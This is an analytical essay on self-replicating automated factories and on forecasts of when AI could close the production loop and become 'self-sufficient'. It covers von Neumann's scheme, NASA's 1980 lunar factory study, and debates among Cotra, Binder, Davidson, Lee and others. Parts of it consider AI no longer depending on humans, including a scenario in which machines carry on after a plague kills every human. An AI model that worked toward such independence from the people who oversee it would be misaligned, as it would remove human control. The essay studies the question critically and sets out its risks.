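# Self-Replicating Automated Factories and the Risk That Machines Displace Humans

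## What it means for factories to reproduce themselves

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that together can produce another such set. No single machine has to copy itself, but a large enough collection of furnaces, lathes, robots, power plants and computers might be able to make every item in the collection, and it could then grow without people adding to it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the late 1940s. In the 1970s, space engineers took up the idea as a way to build industry on the Moon, where human workers would be very expensive. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has given the idea new importance on Earth, because software that can plan production and steer robots could replace the people who now run factories. An AI in charge of such factories might become what the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "self-sufficient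 AI", meaning AI that no longer depends on humans. Some writers also expect self-replicating machines to compete with humans as another species would.

The process starts at a mine, where excavators dig iron ore, bauxite, copper ore and quartz. Furnaces turn the iron ore into steel, and electrolytic cells turn refined bauxite into aluminium. An arc furnace uses carbon to strip the oxygen from the quartz, leaving raw silicon, which a chemical plant makes pure enough for solar cells and chips. Mills roll the metals into sheet, bar and wire. Machine tools cut the bars into shafts and gears, winding machines wrap copper wire around steel cores to make motors, and a chip plant prints circuits on silicon wafers. Robots assemble the motors, gears, chips and sensors into more robots. Some of these replace worn-out machines at the old site. The rest go to new ground, where they open another mine,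 put up another power plant and build a second set of furnaces, mills, machine tools and chip plants. Once the second set is running, the two sets can start building a third and a fourth.

Industry already carries out all of these steps, and machines do most of the heavy work. People do the rest, such as changing cutting tools, clearing jams, finding out why a batch failed, repairing conveyors, ordering spare parts and designing replacements. Loop closure is the point at which a system of machines can make, power, repair and operate everything needed to copy itself without human labour.

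*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study, divides closure into three requirements. Matter closure means that the system can obtain all the materials it needs and make all its own parts from them. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build itself. Information closure means that it can command and control every process involved. A system can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a lunar factory that workers on Earth control remotely might make all its own parts and power but still lack information closure.

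A factory that is closed in this sense still takes in ore and sunlight, just as an animal takes in food, but it collects and manages these flows itself. Some engineers have objected that a machine system cut off from all outside matter and energy could not copy itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. That is true, but closure does not require such isolation.

Closure also comes in degrees, measured as the share of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how that a system can supply itself. The figure depends heavily on the method of counting, so a percentage means little unless the method is given. For example, if a 60-kilogram robot contains 200 grams of chips and sensors, a factory that can make everything else in the robot has a closure of 99.7% by mass. If the chips and sensors make up a third of the robot's cost, closure by value is only 67%, and if they account for 50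 of its 500 kinds of part, closure by kinds is 90%.

### Von Neumann's scheme

For a long time, many people thought machine reproduction was impossible in principle, based on two arguments that sound convincing. The first was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as an assembly line does when it makes cars. The second was that self-copying leads to an infinite regress. To copy itself, a machine must contain a full description of itself, but that description is part of the machine, so it must also contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

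Von Neumann's answer uses four components. A constructor, A, can build any machine out of a given stock of parts if it receives a description of that machine. A copier, B, can duplicate any description without acting on it. A controller, C, operates the other two in the right order. The fourth component is the description itself, which one can picture as a tape. Write d(A+B+C) for a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. The complete parent machine is then A+B+C together with d(A+B+C), and it reproduces as follows:

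1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which reads it as instructions and builds a new A+B+C. This offspring has no tape yet.
2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate tape into the offspring and switches it on.

The offspring now consists of A+B+C and d(A+B+C), just like the parent. This avoids the regress because the tape describes only the three machines, not itself, and is simply copied into the next generation. IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines*, an overview of the field, calls this double use of the instructions, as a program to execute and as data to copy, the key insight of the design. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to build proteins and separately copying it for the daughter cell. Biologists could see the parallel only after Watson and Crick described the structure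 of DNA in 1953, several years after von Neumann's analysis.

Under this scheme, a machine can also build machines at least as complex as itself, because the constructor builds whatever the tape describes and the tape can be any length. If the tape describes A+B+C plus another machine D, each generation produces both a copy of itself and a D. A self-replicating factory could make useful goods in this way. Offspring inherit any change to the tape, whether deliberate or accidental, so even this abstract scheme raises the question of whether replicators could evolve.

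Von Neumann described a physical version only informally. In it, a machine floats in a sea of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part that the tape calls for, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together. His rigorous version, which followed a suggestion by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, takes place on an unlimited grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a machine on this grid with a computer, a memory and an arm that could turn blank squares into any pattern of inactive ones, including a copy of the whole machine, which the original then activates. He proved that the design works, which shows that machine reproduction involves no logical contradiction.

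The proof does not cover ore or furnaces, however. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the machine in the sea of parts does not have to make its parts, which are already sophisticated components. In an extreme case they describe, a row of industrial robots is finished except for the fuses, and only the first robot has one. It takes another fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then works too. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but nearly all the work went into building the two robots beforehand. At the opposite extreme would be a machine that could assemble its copy from a random cloud of atoms. Real replicators, including human beings, fall somewhere between the two.

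In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for whatever a replicator relies on from outside. According to *More Recent Developments*, a history of self-replicator research since the 1960s, Zuse said the frame may include raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools, and he judged a replicator's independence by how complex its frame has to be. Asking how complex a frame a proposed system needs is more useful than asking whether it "really" reproduces.

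### NASA's lunar factory of 1980

NASA made the first detailed attempt to replace the sea of parts with actual soil. In 1979 Robert Frosch, then head of the agency, argued in a speech that 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon could reproduce for 20 years and grow into an industry able to make some nine million tonnes of aluminium a year. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the leaders of the agency's ten-week summer study in 1980 had meant to avoid the subject as too controversial. Frosch personally insisted on including it, and four participants left their team to set up their own. One of the four, Robert Freitas, edited the study's report and later wrote the 2004 book with Ralph Merkle. The report and the book are the two main sources on the engineering of closure, so these sources are not independent, and both come from people who favoured the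 project.

In the more developed of the team's designs, a lander delivers a 100-tonne seed, the first set of machines, which people build and from which later copies grow. Over its first year, the seed unpacks itself into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into slabs of basalt for a floor, and mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry the soil in. A chemical section extracts elements from the soil, largely with acid, a fabrication section makes them into parts, and an assembly section joins the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells provides about 1.7 megawatts, and a central computer runs everything. After that year, the factory would make its own weight in new factory every year.

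The 100-tonne mass and one-year replication time were both starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much, and partly because it fell in the middle of earlier estimates for other projects. The replication time was a "strawman", a provisional figure for testing a design. The team then estimated how heavy each subsystem would have to be to meet that target, and the totals ran from 63 to 146 tonnes. Because 100 tonnes falls within this range, the team considered the design tentatively feasible, but warned that the numbers were crude. The exercise was a check that the assumptions fit together, not a forecast of how quickly a real factory could copy itself.

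The report's figures for closure need even more care. The figure that people usually quote, 90 to 96%, comes from earlier studies of factories in space and does not refer to the lunar seed. Those factories would make products such as solar cells but would not copy themselves. Earth would have had to send the remaining 4 to 10%, the components that the factories could not make. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", by analogy with the vitamins that the human body cannot make. The report's examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

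For the seed itself the team calculated closure only for chemical elements. For each element it worked out an extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 93%. Lunar soil is about 13% iron. If half of a factory's mass were iron, *R* for iron would be 0.5 / (0.93 × 0.132), or about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The factory has to dig enough soil to supply its rarest ingredient. Carbon makes up only about 0.01% of the soil, so a factory that was 1% carbon would have to process about 103 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of itself.

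The team applied this method to three recipes. All of them exceeded 90% closure by mass with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, but full closure took much more. The lunar factory's own recipe, with 18 elements, needed 45 kilograms. An average of the materials that people consume, with 28 elements, needed 1,631, and a recipe with the 84 elements that American industry uses needed 2,984. The team's advice is still good. Designers who want a closed system should build it from a few common elements, but if they only want cheap output, they should stop at 90 or 95% closure and import the rest.

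But a factory with plenty of pure silicon may still be unable to make a chip. To prove parts closure, the team would have had to list every kind of screw, spring and bearing in the seed and then show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, estimates that compiling such a list would take tens of thousands of hours, and does not provide one. Instead, it gives a rough estimate of a million parts, averaging 100 grams and belonging to perhaps a thousand kinds, and argues that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser cutting could produce most of the common ones. At a million parts a year, the casting robot would have to form a mold about every 30 seconds. The argument does not cover electronics. The appendix allows 7 tonnes for the machines that would make them, while a summary table in the main report allows 3,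 which suggests that little had been worked out about them. The 1980 study therefore contains no estimate of its factory's closure by kinds of part, the figure that loop closure depends on most.

NASA's new leadership did not fund the project. Some later designs need less equipment at the start. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed in 2013 to land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would steer the first machines, which could not fully copy themselves. Later generations would run themselves and make more and more of their own parts until the industry reached closure. The seed could be much simpler than NASA's because it would not need closure from the start.

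### Parts closure and the example of a national industry

Freitas and Merkle define a factory as having parts closure if it can make every component that would be left after completely disassembling the factory and all its machines. If there is even one component it cannot make, the factory cannot fully copy itself.

Designing a factory that passes this test is difficult because each machine added to it may need parts that the factory cannot yet make. If the factory cannot make ball bearings, the designer adds a bearing grinder. The grinder has abrasive wheels, so the designer adds a machine to make those, and that machine has a kiln with heating elements that nothing in the factory can make. The NASA team saw that whether the list of parts ever ends depends on *m*, the average number of further parts that each part requires. An initial list of *N* parts grows to *N*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …).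 This never ends if *m* is 1 or more, but if *m* is less than 1 the list stops at *N*/(1 − *m*), so a thousand parts become 2,000 if *m* is 0.5 and 20,000 if *m* is 0.95. Reuse keeps *m* low, since one lathe can cut the shafts for hundreds of different machines, including other lathes.

Two engineers in NASA's circle correctly argued that the list must end, because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts and can be made with a finite number of operations. But a finite list can still be much too long for a factory of 100 tonnes, or of a million tonnes.

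Existing industry provides a better argument. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who calls the factories of the United States an existence proof because together they can plainly produce more factories. The present ones could not have come from anywhere else. The argument needs a small correction, because the United States imports many machines and components, and only the industry of the whole world has no imports. With that correction, it is hard to dispute that there is a set of machines that can make every kind of machine in the set.

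World industry depends on people, however, and critics have objected that such an economy proves nothing about machines, because people reproduce by their own means. Freitas and Merkle reply first that medicine might abolish ageing, so that a population that never had children could keep the factories going for ever. This is speculative, and it misses the point, since the factories would still need human workers. They also reply that a manufacturing system which produces all of its own structure deserves to be called self-replicating, whether humans or computers control it. This definition is reasonable, but it concedes the critics' point. World industry demonstrates closure of matter and energy, and leaves open whether machines could do the workers' jobs.

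For information closure, Freitas and Merkle offer a different existence proof: computer viruses, which copy themselves without help. This proof is much weaker, because a virus spreads through computers that people have built, powered and connected, and copying a file is a far smaller task than running a smelter or finding the fault in a jammed press. A virus is closer to the robot with the fuse.

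The same care is necessary with big, integrated factories. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in iron ore, coal, rubber and limestone and sent out finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making cars. To copy itself, though, River Rouge would also have had to make blast furnaces, stamping presses and the 100 miles of railway on its site, and nobody claims that it did.

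### A factory that is 96% closed

Suppose a 100-tonne factory has a closure of 96% by mass, the upper figure from the early space studies. For each copy, it makes 96 tonnes itself and imports 4. This cuts the freight that rockets have to carry by a factor of 25. But the factories still cannot multiply by themselves, because a million copies need 4 million tonnes of imported parts, which an industry outside the system has to make and deliver.

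Stockpiling imports helps little, because doubling the stockpile allows the factories to double in number only one more time. Starting from one factory, ten doublings produce 1,023 copies and use about 4,100 tonnes of imports. An eleventh doubling needs about another 4,100 tonnes.

Now suppose that the engineers remove nearly all the imports. NASA's appendix gives a rough count of a thousand kinds of part, with a thousand pieces of each at 100 grams, so each kind weighs 100 kilograms in total. A factory that can make every kind except one has a closure of 99.9%, both by mass and by number of kinds. Without deliveries of the missing kind, it still produces only nearly complete factories that do not run. Even a very light missing part may require a large industry somewhere else, since Freitas and Merkle cite Friedman's remark that it takes many tonnes of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips.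 Mass is the right measure for estimating shipping costs, but it gives almost no indication of whether a factory can reproduce without imports.

The example helps distinguish three things that news reports and enthusiasts tend to treat as the same. The NASA team's development plan covers all three in order of difficulty.

The easiest form of self-reproduction is for robots to help assemble robots. The team's plan begins with a robot arm that builds a second arm from supplied parts and loads its own program into it. The second arm then has to build a third. Something close to this has existed for decades. Freitas and Merkle report that at a plant in Japan that opened in 1998, a two-armed Fanuc robot assembles smaller Fanuc robots, and they describe the robots there as effectively self-replicating, "given parts". That condition assumes the mines, smelters, bearing makers and chip plants needed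 to produce the parts. Assembly alone does not replace them, however much of it robots do in the robot factories of 2026. Laboratory replicators have the same limitation. Researchers have built sets of blocks and small robotic modules that join into copies of themselves, and one group made "self-replicating circuits" from transistors set in LEGO bricks, but in each case people had made the pieces beforehand and laid them out in a prepared setting.

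Making most of its own parts is much harder for a factory. In the NASA plan, this stage begins when the robot receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots. It must then make the parts for its copies, the machines that make those parts, and the parts of those machines. A modest example is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer from 2005 that can print a substantial fraction of its own components. It makes parts and leaves the assembly to a person, the reverse of the Fanuc plant. Our 96% factory also belongs at this stage. It could multiply industrial output enormously, but its suppliers could still stop it by withholding a few tonnes of goods.

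A closed loop needs all of this and more. The last stage of the NASA plan supplies only natural soil and ore, so the machines must refine every metal and mix every process chemical, in sufficient quantity and fast enough to replace what wears out. They must also find faults, make repairs and change the plan when a seam of ore runs out, all without human help. The only system known to have closed the loop for materials, parts and energy is the industry of the whole world, which relies on several billion workers. Nobody knows how much smaller a complete machine economy could be. In 1982 the NASA team called the minimum size unknown, and its own figure of 100 tonnes was a guess that it never tested against a list of parts.

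## The case that the loop will close within about a decade

In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January, Cotra (2026) wrote that a self-sufficient population of AI systems, which would close the loop, might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. She imagines a plague that kills every human in early 2036, and thinks the machines left behind could probably go on multiplying for centuries. They would have to maintain the power plants and data centres and, to expand, run the whole chain of production from quartz mine to chip plant. Cotra agrees that no AI system can do this today.

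Cotra's forecast covers deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run power plants through robots would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the plants and nobody had built the robots. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and if a supplier is slow to automate, they can enter its business themselves. She also expects earlier AI systems to be doing much of the work by the time AI has those abilities, so the companies will only need to swap in better ones. Her argument is more convincing for software and chip design than for mines and power grids, where permits and construction can take years whoever does the work.

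### Why robots might soon become useful

Cotra explains the reasons for the forecast most clearly in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. They start with humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and can work in places and with tools designed for people. Manufacturers already make thousands a year, but the robots do little useful work. Cotra thinks poor control software limits them more than poor hardware, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. This matters for timing because a company can copy better software to every existing robot at once, but has to manufacture better hands or joints one by one.

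Some evidence supports Cotra's view. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that better software has often made up for limited hardware. For example, robots from the company Physical Intelligence do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But a few demonstrations don't establish whether the same is true of most factory work, and Cotra herself wants to know more about the limits of robot hands. She asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall with experience. If not, engineers lack some piece of knowledge, and nobody can say when they will find it.

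Another difficulty is the number of jobs. AI companies have an obvious reason to automate chip plants, but a chip plant depends on thousands of other products, and training an AI for each of them may not be profitable. Cotra answers with the history of software. Programmers at first automated mental work one task at a time, with separate programs for arithmetic and chess. Later, companies trained models on a very broad range of material, and the same models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. Most machines for physical work are still limited to one kind of task, and even a self-driving car can only drive. Developers have now begun to train robots more broadly, by having them imitate people and by rewarding them when they succeed at a task. If this works as it did for language, a robot could take over a job at an obscure supplier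 without being trained specifically for it.

AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures them, can readily supply, and Cotra expects the gap to widen. Anyone who could build and staff chip plants faster would therefore profit, but a shortage of trained workers is one of the things slowing construction outside Taiwan. Much of these workers' skill is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Cotra sees two ways AI could acquire it. Companies could train AI systems directly on the workers' tasks, because that would be profitable. Or the systems could become good enough at learning to work out an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error, doing it badly at first and then improving.

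Cotra's ten-year estimate is a judgment, not the output of a model. She expects companies to automate physical and mental work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent in general. She says she would push back her dates for robots if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next two or three years. She would also like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count how many people it needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, a number that should start to fall soon if her dates are right.

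### From remote work to physical work

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, describes in more detail how clever software could lead to robot labour. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. AI that can do essentially every job a person can do remotely is enough for his argument. Current systems cannot do this, and Binder reports that he has tried to automate his own job and failed. He claims that if AGI arrives, machines will take over physical production as well.

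Binder's first premise is that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate machinery. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require a good understanding of space and how objects move. Some remote jobs require real-time control, and nearly all require continual learning. An AI with these skills could learn to operate a crane much as a person does, and people become passable at most machines within hours and proficient within months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, from the longer series behind his article, Binder adds that an AI able to replace remote workers must already be good at picking up unwritten know-how. Once one copy has learned a trade, its owner can duplicate it as often as needed.

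How much this premise proves depends on what counts as a remote job. If steering a robot from a distance counts, the premise is true almost by definition, but AGI becomes harder to build and may arrive later. If only office work counts, the premise is a prediction that an AI able to do office work will also be able to operate machines. Binder concedes that it is logically possible for an AI to do paperwork and programming but be unable to run a machine. He thinks this unlikely, and points out that language models can already direct a robot arm or fly a drone in a rudimentary way. Large models are too slow for fine movements, so developers pair them with a faster system that controls the motors.

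The next premise is that existing robot bodies could do many more jobs if they were better controlled. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. In each case, the machine could do skilled work because a skilled person controlled it. Factories have had arms stronger and more precise than a human arm for over half a century, but the arms could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. This programming often cost several times as much as the arm.

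Robot hands remain much worse than human ones, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn real dexterity because they lack our sense of touch. Binder accepts that human hands are better but thinks that production rarely needs them. People who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable with almost no feeling. A factory can also bolt the welding torch to the machine so nothing has to grip it. The examples show that an intelligent operator can do a lot with a crude tool. They are weaker evidence on speed and cost, since companies used remote manipulators mainly where a person could not go, and slow work was acceptable there.

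Binder then argues that robots would be cheap to make. Like a car, a humanoid consists of metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, so at the car industry's production volumes it should cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Denain and Rivière broadly support him on parts, finding that the world makes enough of most components that they would not limit robot production soon. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb.

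If all this is right, labour becomes something factories can make. Today, a company that wants more machines must also find people to run them. With AGI, it could order robot workers from a factory, and those robots could build the next robot factory. Binder considers this the decisive change because it removes the limit that the supply of workers has always placed on physical production.

### What a robot would earn

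To show how strong the incentive would be, Binder compares the price of a robot with the wages it would save. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the sum in full. A year has 8,760 hours. A robot that works through all of them and replaces labour at $30 an hour does work worth

$30 × 8,760 = $262,800 a year,

or about $260,000. If the robot costs $30,000, it earns back its price in 30,000 / 262,800 = 0.114 years, which is about six weeks. Since an employee works around 2,000 hours a year, one robot body stands in for roughly four full-time workers.

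Binder prices the computing separately. He estimates that a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could do the thinking for about 130 workers and would pay for itself in about a week. At the $70,000 a year per worker that he uses elsewhere, it would take about two and a half weeks, which hardly affects the conclusion. The estimate of how much computing matches a human brain matters far more, because the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude.

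The six-week figure depends on strong assumptions about reliability and skill. Binder assumes that the robot never stops to charge, wait for materials or be repaired, that it works as fast and as well as the person it replaces, and that nobody has to supervise it or finish the parts of the job it cannot do. He also leaves out the benefits, breaks and management that make an employee cost more than the hourly wage, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction.

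Some of these assumptions could be badly wrong and the case would still hold. A robot that works half the hours at half a person's pace earns about $66,000 a year and repays $30,000 in five and a half months. At a price of $100,000 it would need about 18 months, which many factory owners would still accept. Breakdowns are a more serious problem. Even Binder's ideal robot earns only about $5,000 a week, so it would never repay its price if it failed every week and each repair cost more than that. Missing skills could be just as costly, because an employer who needs a person standing by has to pay for both. The $30 is also today's price of human labour, which plentiful robots would push down. The six weeks therefore measure the profit available to the first buyers, not the time a robot needs to build another robot.

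### Which jobs the machines would have to do

A closed loop does not need every human occupation. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, to work out the makeup of an economy that exists only to produce more of itself. It would consist mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry. It would not need waiters, babysitters or lawyers, so the loop could close even if AI cannot replace them.

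Binder then breaks the remaining occupations down into tasks using O*NET, an American database of what workers do. More than half of the labour is either unnecessary or can be done remotely, such as record-keeping and coordination. Operating vehicles and cranes accounts for 6%, and reading instruments or judging things by eye for 8%. The remaining 33% requires movement and hands. Half of this manual work takes place in factories, where designers can arrange everything to suit the machines, while 32% of it is outdoor work in less predictable places and 18% is maintenance and repair.

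He expects factory work to be the easiest for robots. Engineers could leave the routine motions to ordinary programs and have an AI step in when something goes wrong. In 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who used to work at Google, published a list of manipulation tasks that he considered beyond the robots of the time. Within months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, again with simple grippers. Holson has since set harder tasks that robots have not yet done. Binder also names a job that is hard to automate in ordinary factories. To make the wiring for a car or a machine, people thread floppy cables along a set route, and no machine does the whole job.

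Repair is harder still, since breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. By Binder's figures it makes up only about 6% of all the labour (18% of 33%), but the loop stays open without it, just as it does when one kind of part is missing. His evidence is also weaker here. He says a rigorous study of construction would grade each task in turn, which he has not done. Instead, he judges that the remaining work looks coarse and heavy enough for machines.

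Binder also replies that a few tasks left to humans would matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He thinks AI would probably have automated the last tasks by then. This is a good argument for rapid growth with people still involved, but it does not show that the loop would close, because an industry 20 times larger would still stop without its workers.

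### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how machines could replace people gradually as today's factories develop into closed ones. It defines an "industrial explosion" as accelerating physical growth driven by robot factories that build more and better robot factories, and divides the process into three stages.

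It would begin with AI directing human workers. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they do and advise them in real time. It could also improve the layout of whole factories and coordinate large projects. No robot has to improve for this to happen, which is why Davidson and Hadshar put it first. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold by multiplying three rough gains:

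- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good instruction might double output per worker.
- The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple it.
- People who lose office jobs to AI would move into manual work, which might double the number of manual workers.

*The Industrial Explosion* multiplies 2 × 3 × 2 to get 12, which it rounds to ten. The version on the forum LessWrong says that this could happen within a few years.

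The estimate is probably too high. The best firms owe part of their lead to better workers, whom the calculation has already counted, and part to better machines, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply. Doubling the workforce would also require roughly twice as much equipment and material. With no extra workers, multiplying 1.5 for instruction by 3 for organisation gives a 4.5-fold gain. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are unsure of the figures. But even a threefold gain would give AI a large industry to work with before robots are ready.

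Fully autonomous robot factories come next. As robots improve, people keep only the jobs at which they are still relatively good, until robots do everything better and the loop closes. Davidson and Hadshar, too, expect arrays of machines to reproduce collectively rather than robots to copy themselves individually. Their payback estimate is more cautious than Binder's. They assume that a robot costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and is twice as productive as the average person. Such a robot would pay for itself in five months.

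In the last stage, the machines become very small, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Bacteria, for example, can double in hours. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe this stage as atomically precise manufacturing.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the automation of mental work and to go more slowly at first, partly because training data is scarcer. Documents already record a great deal of office work, but recording how people do physical tasks is expensive. This weakens Cotra's comparison with language models, which had vast amounts of text to learn from. Cameras on AI-directed workers might fill part of the gap.

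The three stages don't imply a date, and Binder doesn't offer one, since he writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum made the fair point that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about its likelihood. For the loop to close by 2036, AGI would have to arrive several years earlier, and that part of the case depends on forecasts of AI progress like Cotra's. These researchers also didn't reach their views independently. Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's work, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their methods.

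### Chains of simple machines

Much of this debate concerns humanoid robots, but the engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks they have little place in advanced manufacturing. In *Toward deep automation*, he points out that mass production relies on long chains of simple machines, each repeating one motion.

Drexler imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A general-purpose robot would perform them one after another, so 1,000 robots working side by side would finish, on average, one product in the time a robot takes for one motion. A chain of 1,000 single-motion devices also finishes one product per motion, because every device works on a different item at the same time. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain makes ten times as many products for a hundredth of the cost, or 1,000 times as much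 output for the same money. These figures are illustrative, but any bottling plant works on the same principle.

On this view, humanoids fill in for people in factories designed for people. They may be useful at the start, when someone has to assemble one-off machines from unique parts, and then matter less and less. The cost of designing so many specialised machines holds automation back, and Drexler expects AI to take over the design work. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers could then make the unique parts. He cites a BBC report on a Chinese maker of chess-playing robots. The company said its robotic arm would have pushed the price to around $40,000, but that AI helped its engineers bring the cost down to $1,000.

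Drexler's point helps the case for early closure because it removes the need for a robot that can do everything a person can. But a factory full of specialised machines contains many more kinds of part than a workshop with a few versatile ones, which makes parts closure harder to reach. Versatile tools that build the specialised machines would shorten the list of parts, but nobody has shown that the list would be short enough. Drexler also calls the work that needs human-like adaptability the hardest to automate and the least important, because it comes up rarely. Such work matters little to costs, but machines in a closed loop must do it too, and Drexler himself allows for human labour when needed.

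### A route without robots

Cotra thinks the loop could close through something other than robots. AI systems far more intelligent than any human might direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. In her January post, she suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which build themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

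Such machines would avoid most of the obstacles to closing an industrial loop. A bacterium takes in simple chemicals and makes all its own working parts, so it needs no smelter, bearing factory or chip plant. Living cells prove that self-copying on this scale is possible, but not that anyone could design such a machine to order or that it could run an AI. Bacteria do no computing of the kind that AI needs. The new machines would have to do that computing themselves or build and power conventional computers, which would bring back much of the supply chain. Davidson and Hadshar see a similar problem. To be useful to people, the tiny replicators they describe would have to go on to build all the machines of a modern economy, following either built-in instructions or orders from an AI.

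Nobody has a design for machines like these, and Cotra offers no timetable for them. She claims only that it is hard to justify giving them a very low probability. The limits of today's robots are weak evidence about this route, because it depends on how fast an AI much smarter than the best scientists could discover radically new technology, and no such AI has ever existed. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks the necessary technology might take decades to develop.

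## The case that people will stay necessary for decades

Timothy B. Lee mostly doubts that AI will soon have the machines it needs to be self-sufficient. Before his debate with Cotra, he wrote that he would not be surprised if AI acquired the necessary mental abilities within ten years. In the debate, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, gives 50 years as his median, and allows a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives. He says these numbers rest on intuition. He has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and in his experience machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people predict.

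Part of Lee's timeline is a simple manufacturing estimate. Once somebody has a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before the world has between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. This is not especially pessimistic, since manufacturers that made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year would pass 100 million in total after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. Lee agrees with Cotra that costs and production become predictable once such a trend has started, but they disagree about whether it has. Cotra thinks today's robot bodies may be good enough, and ten years of doubling from 10,000 a year would give about 10 million of them. Lee thinks nobody has yet built the kind of robot that should be counted.

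### Hands and the sense of touch

Brooks gives the fullest version of the argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. His main example is the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Robots that dance well still have difficulty doing this.

Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. To show how much people depend on them, he cites two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long. She can still see, and can still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of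 her hand. Because the films show one person doing a familiar task without a sense she normally uses, they are better evidence that people rely on touch than that a machine would have to.

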